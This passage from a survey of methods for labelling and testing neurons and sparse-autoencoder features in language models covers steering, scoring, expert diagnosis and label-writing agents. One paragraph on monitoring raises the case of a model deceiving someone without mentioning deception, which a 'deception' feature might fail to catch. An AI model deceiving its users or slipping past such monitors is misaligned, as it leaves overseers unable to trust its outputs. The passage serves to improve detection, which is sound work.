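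Strong steering can push a model into states it never enters on its own. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen added vectors of length up to 1,000 to Qwen3-1.7B's internal vector, which had an average length of about 1,577 on their prompts. At baseline, the model gave a disclaimer about being an AI in 87.5% of its answers to identity questions. Turning up the "AI self-disclaimer" feature to +1,000 reduced this to zero. At +500, the model instead wrote like a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of the samples were fully coherent.

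A feature in Gemma 2 2B behaved similarly and gave cleaner text, with a collective "we" replacing the disclaimer at a setting of −200. So a label can fit a feature at one strength and fail at another, and steering at a single strength won't reveal this. It is unclear how often this happens. A planned check of the 50 top-ranked Qwen features found no other coherent switch, because the text had already broken down at the strengths where its style changed.

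Testers can respond by using values that the unit takes on real inputs, as swap tests do. With SAEs they can also avoid some accidental damage. An SAE's reconstruction of the internal vector h is imperfect, so replacing h with an edited reconstruction changes the feature and removes the reconstruction error at the same time. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the intended change:

h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

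where z and z′ are the feature activations before and after the edit and D is the decoder. They acknowledge that h′ may still be a vector the model would never produce.

Even a swap between two real inputs can create an unnatural state. Makelov and colleagues consider two directions inside an MLP layer. The first differs between prompts A and B, but later layers ignore it. The second could change the answer, but has the same value on both prompts. Write the activations along the two directions as (4, 0) on A and (0, 0) on B. Now transfer A's value along the diagonal between them, v = (1, 1)/√2, into B:

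patched B = (0, 0) + (4/√2)v = (2, 2)

The value along the second direction is now 2, although it was 0 on both prompts. The answer can change as predicted, but through a route the model wasn't using. Makelov and colleagues found this in two real tasks, one about which of two named people receives something and one about recalling facts.

They found their directions by searching for ones that changed the answer. A neuron is fixed in advance, so nobody can tailor it to pass the test. It could still pass misleadingly if other neurons normally cancel its effect and the swap changes only that neuron.

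Turning a feature up can change the output through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. That makes the result misleading if the label is supposed to explain how the model normally reaches its answer, but it hardly matters to someone who only wants to know what turning the feature up does. Lamsiyah and colleagues accept that a feature can be useful for control even when the proposed mechanism is wrong.

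### Easy descriptions and unreliable judges

Another objection is that a strong enough intervention is trivial to describe, so testers compare features at equal KL divergence. They still need to check that the text is readable, and the usual checks can fail. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found settings where standard checks for loops and abnormal length detected no breakdown, even though word variety had fallen to a third of normal.

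Shafran and Geva found that when interventions were mild enough to keep the text fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to tokens already in the top 2.5%. Gentle steering may therefore miss an effect that the prompt doesn't favour, but stronger steering may break the text.

The judge in these tests is usually a language model, and it may find a theme that isn't there. Detection and fuzzing also rely on language models, but the models' answers can be checked against recorded activations. Answers in the test that Gur-Arieh and colleagues use can be checked too, because the testers know which of the three sets of texts is correct. When a model rates how strongly a text expresses a concept, there is no known answer to check the rating against.

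### Two properties and two scores

A third view is that the two sides measure different things. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call describing a feature a "two-faceted problem" and argue that a faithful description must cover both what activates the feature and what it promotes.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, show how much a feature's activations and effects can differ. They project each feature onto the vocabulary to find the 20 tokens it should promote most. The *input score* is the share of the feature's strongest activating tokens that are among those 20. The *output score* measures how high the best of the 20 ranks, and how probable it becomes, when they amplify the feature after the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

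Features seldom have both a high input score and a high output score. One early-layer feature fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score near zero. Turning it up strongly makes the model write "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". A later-layer feature has an output score of 0.81 and an input score of zero, and makes the model write fluently about hair. In the Gemma models that Arad and colleagues tested, input scores were high in early layers, output scores were high in late layers, and both were low in the middle.

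These scores don't involve written labels. A low input score means only that a feature's inputs differ from the tokens it promotes, and those inputs may still be easy to describe. The results support the idea that features have different roles, but they don't show how often people's labels for them are wrong.

If a label's input and effect scores differ, averaging them hides what a user needs to know. A label that scores 0.9 on inputs and 0.3 on effects has the same average as one that scores 0.6 on both, but the first is much better for searching text. Requiring every label to describe both inputs and effects may also be too demanding for features like the one that promotes words about reputation, because no short phrase fits its inputs.

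### Whether activation scores predict steering

The dispute would matter less in practice if labels that predict activations well also tended to belong to features that steer well. To test this, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs across three language models, five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity. For each SAE, a language model wrote labels for 1,000 features and predicted which unseen texts would activate those features. The SAE's interpretability score was the average accuracy of these predictions.

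They then steered with 100 of the features while the model followed ordinary instructions. A judge rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scores 0.

The rank correlation between the two scores, Kendall's τ, was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. This means that in a random pair of SAEs, the one with the higher interpretability score also steered better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

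Some of this link may come from sparsity. Among SAEs with the same target sparsity, the average correlation was only 0.17, and its interval included zero. It was 0.54 for the sparsest SAEs, with about 50 active features per token, and −0.22 for those with about 520, though the negative correlation could easily be chance. All of these numbers compare whole SAEs, so they don't show whether, within one SAE, a feature with a better label is easier to steer.

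Wang and colleagues also report that the link disappears for the features that steer best. Their evidence is a correlation of −0.07 between interpretability and the percentage gain in steering score after they selected better features. Percentage gain can rank SAEs differently from the steering score itself. If one SAE improves from 0.20 to 0.40 and another from 0.10 to 0.25, the second has the larger percentage gain even though the first steers better both before and after. The correlation shows that interpretability doesn't predict how much an SAE benefits from selection, but not whether it predicts steering after selection.

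*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tests the choice of individual features more directly. Ten AI agents searched 131,072 features of a Gemma model for the best feature for each of 20 concepts. They could write texts and see which features fired, but couldn't steer. The highest score by any agent for separating texts about the concept from other texts was 92.9 out of 100, close to the 98.9 for features chosen by experts. The highest steering score by any agent was 31.5, compared with 57.8 for the experts' features. Some of the expert features came from public steering presets, which probably widened the gap. Even so, features that looked almost as good as the experts' by their activations were much less effective for steering.

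*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the features with the highest statistical scores is suboptimal across several steering methods and tasks. Guo and colleagues found that setting features to zero had larger effects on new prompts when the features were chosen by gradient than when they were chosen by correlation. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026), the link between a feature's activation and the car's planned behaviour agreed only moderately with the effect of steering the feature for most of the outputs tested, including braking, but agreed more strongly for sideways movement.

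*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) provides the strongest contrary evidence. Across several model families, simple measures of how well activations separate two sets of examples strongly predicted how well a steering vector would work. Those vectors were all built with one method, from contrasting examples of a chosen behaviour. SAE features are learned without a target behaviour, so the result may not apply to them.

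Many directions can apparently detect a concept about equally well, so a test of detection can't show which of them the model will respond to. When Shafran and Geva restricted probes to directions that the rest of the model is sensitive to, median steering performance improved by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, while accuracy at detecting the concept fell by only 3%.

### Which use needs which test

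The right test depends on what someone plans to do with the label.

| Use | What has to be true | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Searching a body of text | The unit fires on the texts the label describes and few others | Precision and recall on natural text, counting how rare the activations are |
| Monitoring a model | The same, on the text the monitor will meet | The same test on that kind of text, with close negatives |
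| Steering | Turning up the unit has the described effect without spoiling the answer | Steering at the planned strength, with a random direction of equal size as a control |
| Removing or editing knowledge | The model relies on the unit | Changing the unit alone and with related units, then checking other abilities |
| Explaining an answer | The unit carried the information on that kind of input | Swaps between real inputs, with tests for other pathways |

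Monitoring sometimes needs more than an input test. A feature labelled "deception" might fire whenever a text mentions lying, which is enough to find conversations about lying. To test whether it can also catch the model deceiving someone, the tester needs examples where the model deceives without mentioning it and examples where it discusses deception honestly. An intervention could help show whether the feature contributes to the behaviour, but it can't replace those examples, because a feature can influence deception in some cases and be inactive in others.

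For steering, the first thing to measure is the feature's effect. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, Arad and colleagues raised the score of SAE features in one layer of a Gemma model from 0.29 to 0.55, and in a later layer from 0.39 to 0.47, by dropping features with low output scores. Their headline improvement of two to three times is relative to the lower SAE scores that the benchmark's creators had published. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07 in both cases, so prompting can work better than steering with a feature even when the feature's output label is correct.

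## Whether the fault lies in the label writer, the unit or the language

When a label fails a test, the score doesn't show why. The explainer may have overlooked a pattern, the unit may have no pattern to find, or the wording may be so loose that two testers would check it against different texts. Each fault needs a different remedy. A better explainer won't help with a feature that fires on unrelated things, and retraining a sparse autoencoder (SAE) won't help if the explainer keeps missing prefixes.

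### Three experts and one dictionary

In the DECODE study, from November 2026, Kim and colleagues tried to sort failures by cause. They took all 16,384 features of an SAE for one layer of Gemma 2 9B. Each feature had 20 activating passages, five from each quarter of its activation range, and labels from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Each label had detection, fuzzing and embedding scores.

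Three researchers with experience in interpretability each spent about two hours on the diagnosis. They first judged whether pairs of features that add similar directions to the model's vector divided their subject sensibly. Then they judged whether the labels of individual features fit the passages. If a label didn't fit, they decided whether the explainers had missed something in the wording, such as a shared prefix, or in the context, such as topic or tone, or whether the passages had nothing in common. A classifier trained on each expert's decisions then sorted the rest of the dictionary.

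The table gives the number of features each expert decided by hand, then the total after the classifier had finished.

| Diagnosis | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 41 / 8,403 | 40 / 7,567 | 61 / 7,319 |
| No coherent pattern | 16 / 7,123 | 20 / 7,369 | 25 / 7,613 |
| Labels missed the wording | 3 / 70 | 6 / 1,187 | 4 / 820 |
| Labels missed the context | 2 / 731 | 3 / 243 | 2 / 590 |
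| Arbitrary split between two features | 26 / 57 | 16 / 18 | 14 / 42 |

About half of the features (45–51%) counted as well explained. Of the rest, 84–89% had no coherent pattern, which Kim and colleagues attribute to the SAE. The explainers caused the failure for only 5–9% of all features. If that is right, better prompts would fix few of the bad labels in this dictionary.

### How far to trust the diagnosis

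The classifier made more than 99% of these decisions after learning from very few examples. Expert 1 found two features whose labels missed the context, and the classifier extended that category to 731 features. Expert 2 found three, and the classifier extended the category to 243. Among the experts' own decisions, features with no pattern outnumbered explainer failures by 61 to 20, or about three to one. After the classifier had run, the ratio was between five and nine to one. The experts' own decisions aren't a fair sample of the dictionary either, because the system was designed to show them some features that were hard to classify.

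To check the classifier's decisions, Kim and colleagues built a reference set from the 233 features that at least one expert had diagnosed by hand. One of the paper's authors and Claude Opus 4.8 diagnosed each feature separately, and the author then read the model's reasons and chose the final answer. A diagnosis therefore counted as correct if it agreed with one author who had seen a language model's opinion. Kim and colleagues measured agreement by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five diagnoses. The experts' decisions scored 0.60 to 0.65, and the classifier's scored 0.23 to 0.29. The classifier probably does better on ordinary features, since the reference set leans towards difficult ones.

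Experts can change their minds about a label. Expert 2 tended to read the explainers' labels before the passages. For one feature the labels suggested "missing", and expert 2 rejected them after finding few matches in the passages. On a second look, the expert noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and accepted the labels. Kim and colleagues treat this as anchoring, in which an early suggestion influences later judgements. The expert may also have been right the second time. Testing the feature on new sentences about missing things would have helped to settle this, but the experts had only the stored passages. Expert 3 asked for a way to type in new text.

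Kim and colleagues also tried replacing the experts with the system's default score thresholds. The thresholds accepted 84% of the features classed as well explained in the reference set, but also 58% of those classed as having no coherent pattern. This result is plausible because a vague label can score well if it fits more of the activating passages than of the random ones. The exact figure depends on the threshold, which they chose partly because it divides the features into two roughly equal groups. A stricter threshold would have accepted fewer bad labels and rejected more good ones.

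"No coherent pattern" is also broad enough to cover a polysemantic feature with two clear meanings. Kim and colleagues accept that such features may need a category of their own, as may features that are best described by their effects. The Gemma feature that promotes words about reputation has no simple description of its inputs, so an expert who saw only activating passages could easily have called it noise. A quarter of the passages also came from the weakest activations, where even a good feature can look incoherent. Some of the failures that DECODE attributes to the SAE are therefore due to the kind of evidence the experts saw.

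### Two true labels and an arbitrary boundary

A feature can have an accurate label and still be a bad unit. Expert 1 compared two features, one that fired on words starting with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", and one that fired only on "state". The first seemed to fire on every "sta" word except "state". Each label described its own feature well, and the expert noticed the problem only when reading the two together.

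In earlier work, Chanin and colleagues used the term *feature absorption* for a feature that seems to follow one concept but stays silent on some examples of it for no clear reason, while a different feature responds to those examples. Kim and colleagues use a wider term, *incoherent splitting*, for any two features that divide a concept without a sensible boundary. For example, two features might each fire on some mathematical terms, with no discernible reason why a term activates one and not the other.

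The way SAEs learn gives them a reason to do this. Suppose the model's vector for every "sta" word contains a direction u, and its vector for "state" contains u plus a second direction v, at right angles to u. Both have length 1, as do the directions that the SAE's features add. With one feature for u and one for v, the SAE needs both on "state", and their activations add up to 2. But if the second feature adds the combined direction

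(u + v)/√2

it can rebuild the vector for "state" by itself, with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. Because "state" always starts with "sta", the SAE never needs v without u. The reconstruction is just as good, fewer features are active and the sum of activations is smaller, so training rewards a "sta" feature that stays silent on "state".

Tests of single labels can easily miss the gap. Suppose a feature labeled "words starting with 'sta'" fires on all such words except "state". If a tester writes sentences with 20 different "sta" words, including "state", the label has a precision of 0.95. If "state" makes up 40% of the "sta" words in ordinary text, precision there is only 0.60. Adding "except 'state'" to the label would make it accurate, but someone who wanted to detect the prefix would still need both this feature and the one that fires on "state".

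The experts' totals of 18 to 57 such features probably underestimate how common the problem is. The experts compared only features whose directions were fairly similar, and the system treated undecided pairs as sensible divisions by default. Each expert's session found only 23–44% of the arbitrary splits in the reference set.

### Recognising a feature without naming it

One way to rule out the explainer as the source of the fault is to test the feature without a label. In the 2025 version of their study, Paulo and Belrose did this with their *intruder detection* task, which is to pick the odd passage out of five. Four of the passages activate the feature at a similar strength, and the fifth, the intruder, activates other features. Marks show the activating tokens in the four and random tokens in the intruder.

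People identified the intruder 65% of the time across 56 features, compared with 20% for guessing. They would get the same result by recognizing the intruder in 56% of cases and guessing in the rest. When the four passages came from the strongest activations, accuracy was 78%. Accuracy was above 80% for a third of the features and below 30% for about one in seven.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a feature can be understandable without a sentence to describe it. They count a feature as interpretable if a person can grasp its meaning intuitively and tell activating passages from others. This is reasonable, since people recognise plenty of things they can't define, such as a friend's writing style. But the person in this task sees four examples, which may hold far more information than a short phrase. Someone who picks out the intruder has noticed that the four resemble one another more than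 they resemble it, and could do this without knowing exactly when the feature fires.

The evidence is also fairly thin. Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves, on SAEs for a model with only 135 million parameters. A typical feature had 10 to 20 trials. With 15 trials and a true accuracy of 65%, chance alone moves a feature's score by about 12 percentage points either way, so the shares of very good and very bad features are rough estimates.

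A variant of the task suggests that the fault lies partly in the unit. All five passages activate the feature, and the model must pick out the intruder, which activates it at a different strength. If a feature simply switched on for a single concept, nobody could identify the intruder. When the other four passages came from the strongest tenth of activations and the intruder from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B picked the intruder 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Paulo and Belrose take this to rule out the idea that most of their features are both on-or-off and limited to one meaning. For many features, then, a phrase that fits the strong activations may not fit the weak ones, however well the explainer writes. Strangely, when the four passages were weak and the intruder strong, Llama did worse than guessing, at about 13%.

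Researchers could learn more by running intruder detection and a label test on the same features. If people can't find the intruder, a better label probably won't help. If they can find it but the label fails, the explainer or the language is more likely at fault, and asking a person to write the label would help to show which. In the fuzzing tests that Paulo and colleagues ran, human labels did about as well as Llama's. If people recognise a pattern but can't describe it better than Llama can, the problem may be with short descriptions in general. But those tests used different features, so the comparison hasn't been made yet.

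### "Specifically" and "related to"

Even when an explainer has identified the right pattern, it may describe it ambiguously. Huang and colleagues cite one of OpenAI's labels, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". A reader can't tell whether this includes question marks. The label gives a broad class and then a narrower one inside it, without making clear whether the unit should fire on the rest of the broad class. "Years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s" and a label about geographical locations, "particularly related to Shanghai", have the same problem.

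Two testers can read the same label differently and get different scores without either making a mistake. Suppose a neuron fires on every full stop and nothing else. A tester who takes the label to mean full stops will write 20 sentences that end in one, and precision will be 1.0. A tester who takes it to mean all sentence-ending punctuation might write ten sentences that end in full stops, five in question marks and five in exclamation marks, and precision will be 0.5.

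More than 30% of OpenAI's labels, over 90,000 in total, contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues ask whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food, the ingredients of pizza, or both. They also ask whether "words or parts of words related to the prefix 'an'" means words that begin with those two letters or words with any negative prefix, including "un" and "non". Explainers have some incentive to use loose phrases like these, which are hard to prove wrong.

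People normally deal with vagueness by asking what the speaker meant, but a reader of 300,000 stored labels can't ask. One could define a stricter form of English for labels, but Huang and colleagues point out that readers would need training to understand it, which removes the main advantage of ordinary language. They suggest that an existing formal language, such as a programming language, may be better.

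Writing labels as programs would work well for some units. A label for the "don't stop" feature could be a short program that returns true if the token is "stop" and the word before it is "don't" or "won't". A computer could run the program on a billion tokens and count every error, without a scorer who might misread the label. It is much harder to write a program that recognises sarcasm or medical advice. The obvious solution is to have the program call a language model with a description of sarcasm, but this brings back the vagueness of natural language.

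A vague label may also be accurate. If a neuron responded strongly to the 1980s and 2000s and weakly to other decades, "mostly" would be a fair summary of its behaviour. A table of average activations by decade would be more exact but harder to search. Intruder detection avoids the wording problem by using examples, but someone searching a million features for "deception" needs words.

### The late-2026 case for neurons

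People turned to SAE features largely because neurons seemed to respond to too many unrelated things to label. In October and November 2026, several researchers argued that this was a mistake.

Cammarata worked on the 2023 OpenAI project, which found about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The new estimate is that 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs, which leaves 2–4% unexplained. The old and new figures measure different things, since the old one came from automatic labels for a small model and the new ones allow a main job to have "small related offshoots".

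Cammarata's argument relies on those offshoots. One neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" during training, and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic. Another neuron, for the Titanic, seemed to respond to several unrelated things, but it was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to appear. The analysis tool didn't reveal this because it used only the text before each activation. In both cases the unit makes sense, and the confusion comes from incomplete evidence.

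Shone and Dunlap studied what neurons contribute to the model's output. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and that its output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. The 1% figure doesn't include neurons that contribute one concept in a text about cooking and a different one in a text about law, though these would also need a label with two parts.

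Tigges and colleagues tested descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B that AI agents had written after running experiments on each neuron. A judge used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy, but the inactive passages were random text, which made the test easier. In another test, a simulator predicted a neuron's strong activations from its description. Putting those predictions into the model repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. The descriptions also helped produce texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

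Not everyone accepts the larger claim. According to an October 2026 report by newsroomamerica.com, Chris Potts, who co-wrote the 2023 audit with Huang, considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Hilton's objection doesn't contradict the 90% figure, because a model could have neurons with clear individual functions and still be mostly unexplained.

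Researchers disagree partly about what counts as one meaning. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists several criteria they use, including firing on a coherent set of inputs, having a short description and playing a single causal role. A unit can meet one criterion and fail another. The "John" neuron, for example, plays a single causal role but fires on two unrelated kinds of input.

### What cleaner neurons would mean for labels

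If these findings hold up, a bad score for a neuron's label is weaker evidence that the fault lies in the neuron. For the "John" neuron, "makes 'John' more likely" would be a short, clear label, but an explainer needs evidence about the neuron's output to write it.

Neurons also avoid one source of arbitrary boundaries between concepts, because they are parts of the model itself. SAE features come from a second network, which can divide the model's concepts in ways that reduce the number of active features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features. This weakens the usual argument for SAE features, which is that fewer of them are active at a time.

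Weak activations might matter less too. Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass through the model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from roughly the top 3% and bottom 3% of its activations, so a label that covers only those could still explain most of the neuron's effect on the output. A few top examples are still too small a sample for writing such a label, because the top 3% of 10 million tokens is 300,000 activations. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado with a rare second role connected with "Tornado", which a small sample could easily miss.

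Early results for practical use are encouraging. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons using the passages that activated them most strongly, their automatic labels and their outputs. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Because the selection combined all three kinds of evidence, it is unclear how much the labels contributed.

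Explaining a whole answer would still take a great many labels. In one model, Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of 4,096 neurons per layer (7.8%) for each token. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need to keep the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons per token grew about twentyfold. Even with 320 neurons per layer and labels that are right 95% of the time, about 16 labels per layer would be wrong for each token.

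## Methods for writing more faithful labels

An explainer normally reads some activating texts, writes one label, and gets no feedback on whether the label is right. Most attempts to improve labels add that feedback by testing labels on the model, then using the results to revise a label, choose among several, or train the explainer.

### Revising a label with counterexamples

In 2023, OpenAI asked GPT-4 to propose texts that might contradict a label, measured the neuron's activations on them, and had GPT-4 revise the label. Given the label "the word stop", GPT-4 might propose "stop the car". If the neuron doesn't fire on that text, the label needs a condition. This method raised simulation scores, though the scores may understate the benefit. For example, correcting "2000 and 2001" to "2000" makes a label much more accurate, but doesn't raise its score if none of the ten test texts mentions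 2001.

A single sentence also leaves little room to describe a unit with several meanings. Ma and colleagues therefore write structured labels with separate components and refine them with a tree-based search. They report that both changes improve the labels. Unlike a single chain of revisions, a tree search can return to an earlier version if a revision makes the label worse.

Sometimes a counterexample shows that a label should be discarded. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) use a language model to search for counterexamples to the labels of features that supposedly represent reasoning. They also give a simplified mathematical argument for expecting such labels to fail. Reasoning varies widely from text to text, but some cues that accompany it are stable, and training for sparsity can keep the cues while suppressing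 the variation. A faithful label for such a feature would describe the cue.

### Keeping the best of many labels

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, labelled all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by writing many labels for each and keeping the highest-scoring one. They varied the example texts in the prompt to get different labels, then scored each label by simulation on 20 strongly activating texts that the explainer hadn't seen and five random texts.

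Labels for the same neuron can score very differently, so someone who asks for only one may get a poor one. For example, one neuron fires on fragments such as "ab" and "LAB". Of five labels for it, "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, a label about capital letters scored 0.28, and a list of the fragments scored 0.86.

Simulating so many labels with a large model would have been too expensive, so Choi and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to predict activations directly. They also trained GPT-4o mini to write labels like the best ones. Without this training, GPT-4o mini needed about 150 attempts per neuron to match the trained version's best label from 50 attempts. The final run used 25 attempts per neuron and cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron. This per-neuron cost is 230 times what Paulo and colleagues report for writing one label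 per feature.

Picking the highest-scoring of many labels favours labels that scored well by chance. If 25 labels were equally good and chance moved each score by about 0.1, the winner's score would be about 0.2 too high. When Choi and colleagues rescored the winning labels for 100 neurons on new texts, the scores differed by only 0.04 on average. But most of the new texts also came from the neurons' strongest activations, so a label that doesn't cover weaker activations could still score well.

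On those new texts, the automatic labels averaged 0.61, compared with 0.55 for labels by a human expert. The expert could see the scores and revise, but tried only about three labels per neuron. The simulator had also been trained on labels much like the automatic ones, which may have raised their scores. Choi and colleagues checked this by using a Llama 3.1 70B without that training as the simulator. Both averages fell, but the automatic labels still scored slightly higher, at 0.38 compared with 0.34 for the expert's.

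Selecting labels by simulation score helped less on the input and output tests described earlier, adding only a few percentage points. Choi and colleagues themselves found neurons that had labels about the Bible but were also active on unrelated texts, and concluded that a score for precision would be useful.

### Training an explainer to read the feature's direction

*SAEExplainer* trains an explainer that never sees example texts. The explainer is a copy of the model under study, or rather of its instruction-tuned version, and its prompt contains a placeholder where a description of the feature would go. At that position, the method adds the feature's decoder direction v to the explainer's internal vector h:

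h′ = h + (‖h‖ / ‖v‖) v

The fraction gives the added vector the same length as h. The explainer first learns to reproduce existing Neuronpedia labels. Then it writes six labels for each of several thousand other features, and a second language model writes four texts to fit each label. A label's score is the feature's strongest activation on any of the four texts. Training pairs a feature's highest-scoring label with one that scored clearly lower, and makes the explainer more likely to write the first and less likely to write the second. A second round repeats this with labels from the improved explainer.

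Scoring labels by only the strongest activation can favor the less reliable of two labels. Suppose the texts for label A activate a feature at 80, 0, 0 and 0, and the texts for label B activate it at 60 every time. Label A scores higher, and training can push the explainer away from B.

The main test used a stricter measure, *generative accuracy*, which is the share of ten new sentences, written from the label, that activate the feature at more than half its highest recorded value. If that value were 80, A's record would give about 25% and B's 100%. The test used features the explainer hadn't trained on and a different prompt for writing the sentences. On one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the explainer's labels scored 58% and Neuronpedia's default labels scored 34%.

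The first label for one feature was "references to naval ships and their specifications", and none of the sentences written from it activated the feature strongly enough. The final label was about shipbuilding and commissioning, "particularly for ships of the Royal Navy", and all ten sentences written from it did. It's a better guide, but "particularly" leaves it unclear whether French ships also activate the feature. Training doesn't discourage such words, because a sentence writer who sees "Royal Navy" will write about the Royal Navy.

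Human raters gave more independent evidence. In the two-text test described earlier, they averaged 43.67 out of 50 with the trained explainer's labels, 40.67 with labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 31.00 with the default labels. Guessing would give 25. With only three raters, the trained explainer's lead over Claude could easily be due to chance.

Other researchers have tried to label features from their directions alone. *Self-explaining SAE features* (2024) asks the model under study to explain its own feature, with no extra training. The paper reports that this method makes different mistakes from ordinary labelling, so reading both labels may help. However, the results depend heavily on how strongly the experimenter scales the vector. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) instead train the later layers of the explainer. When they insert several directions at once, the label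 combines their meanings, and when they reverse a direction, the label's meaning shifts too. The explainer is therefore responding to the vector, though its label could still be wrong.

Another reason for caution is that the encoder determines when a feature fires, so an explainer given only the decoder direction has to infer the feature's inputs from its outputs. This works best for features whose inputs and outputs are closely related.

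### Whether stronger explainers close the gap

*SAEExplainer* also lets readers compare ordinary labels written by weaker and stronger models. Neuronpedia's default labels come from GPT-4o mini, and the site also has labels by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first three columns give percentages averaged over two layers from each of three models, and the last column gives the human raters' results.

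| Labels | Generative accuracy | Input test | Output test | Raters' correct choices, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 27 | 57 | 59 | 31.00 |
| GPT-5 | 41 | 71 | 63 | 37.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43 | 68 | 62 | 40.67 |
| Trained explainer | 49 | 74 | 67 | 43.67 |

Stronger explainers clearly help with describing inputs, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet did no better than Llama 3.1 70B in the fuzzing tests by Paulo and colleagues. This may be partly because the models in the newer tests are stronger, but the tests also measure different things. Fuzzing against random passages hardly penalises a broad label, while generative accuracy does, because sentences written from a broad label often fail to activate the feature.

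Some evidence suggests that the newer labels are more specific. *SAEExplainer* counted how often the pairs of features whose directions differ most had labels that were among the most similar. This happened for 15.9% of pairs with the default labels, 6.7% with Claude's and 3.7% with the trained explainer's.

Even so, more than half of the sentences written from GPT-5's or Claude's labels failed to activate the feature strongly enough. Some of those sentences will have activated it weakly, and some features may be unreliable however well they are described. On the output test, where guessing gives 33%, the stronger models gained only three or four percentage points over GPT-4o mini. This small gain would make sense if the models were mostly given the same kind of evidence about when the features fire.

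### Letting the explainer run experiments

Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, kept the explainer fixed but let it collect new evidence. GPT-5 reads the ten texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes four hypotheses, one of which should concern texts that don't activate it. For each hypothesis, it writes a test sentence, and the system returns the feature's activation on that sentence. GPT-5 then accepts, rejects or refines the hypothesis, or tests it with another sentence. After testing, it combines the accepted hypotheses into a label, so a feature with two meanings can get a label with two parts. *NeuronScope*, which uses several agents to label neurons, has a similar aim, because a single description of a neuron with several meanings tends to be vague.

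The Neuronpedia label for one feature in Qwen3-4B described English negative contractions ending in "n't". The agent tested "won't" and "don't", found that neither activated the feature, and narrowed the label to "can't". For a feature about locks in computer code, it tested a sentence about the lock on a door. Random passages seldom contain close negatives like these, and the agent found them by asking where its own hypothesis might fail.

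Han and colleagues compared the agent's labels with ordinary labels that GPT-5 wrote from the same examples. Across twelve layers in three models, average generative accuracy was 0.59 for the agent's labels and 0.30 for the ordinary ones. This test closely resembles the agent's own procedure of writing sentences and checking whether they activate the feature. A simulation test on unseen corpus texts with strong, medium and weak activations is better evidence, and there the average correlation rose only from 0.64 to 0.71. With only ten features per layer, the results for individual layers are rough.

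### The SPAR agent and the human experts

In a project for the research programme SPAR, Parkhamchuk and Payne first checked standard labels for faults. They examined the labels that Delphi, EleutherAI's labelling library, gave to 50 features of a Gemma 2 2B SAE, and judged that 19 (38%) failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described the input when the feature was really about the next token, two were factually wrong, and three were unclear or too long. Excluding the last three, whose problem was readability, 16 labels (32%) were unfaithful by their standard. These percentages are rough, because they rest on two people's judgements of features from one layer.

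They then built an agent with tools aimed at these failures. It could look at weaker activations, write sentences meant to disprove its hypothesis, see which tokens the feature promotes, and steer the model. It could also score its label and try again. Labelling each feature cost between $0.39 and $1.70, so labelling a small dictionary of 16,384 features would cost between $6,000 and $28,000.

For comparison, researchers with interpretability experience wrote labels using Neuronpedia, including its prompt-testing and steering tools. The table gives average scores, in percent, for 27 features.

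| Labels by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0 | 58.9 | 85.9 | 67.6 |
| Agent | 80.9 | 76.5 | 87.5 | 81.6 |
| Delphi | 85.1 | 78.8 | 87.5 | 83.8 |

The agent's extra experiments did not improve its scores, and the experts did far worse than either automatic method on detection and fuzzing. Parkhamchuk and Payne see this as weak evidence that many features have no short description that would score higher. The variation in scores gives this some support. The best label by any method averaged 91.6% for features where a single token accounted for at least half of the activation, and 76.7% for features spread over many tokens.

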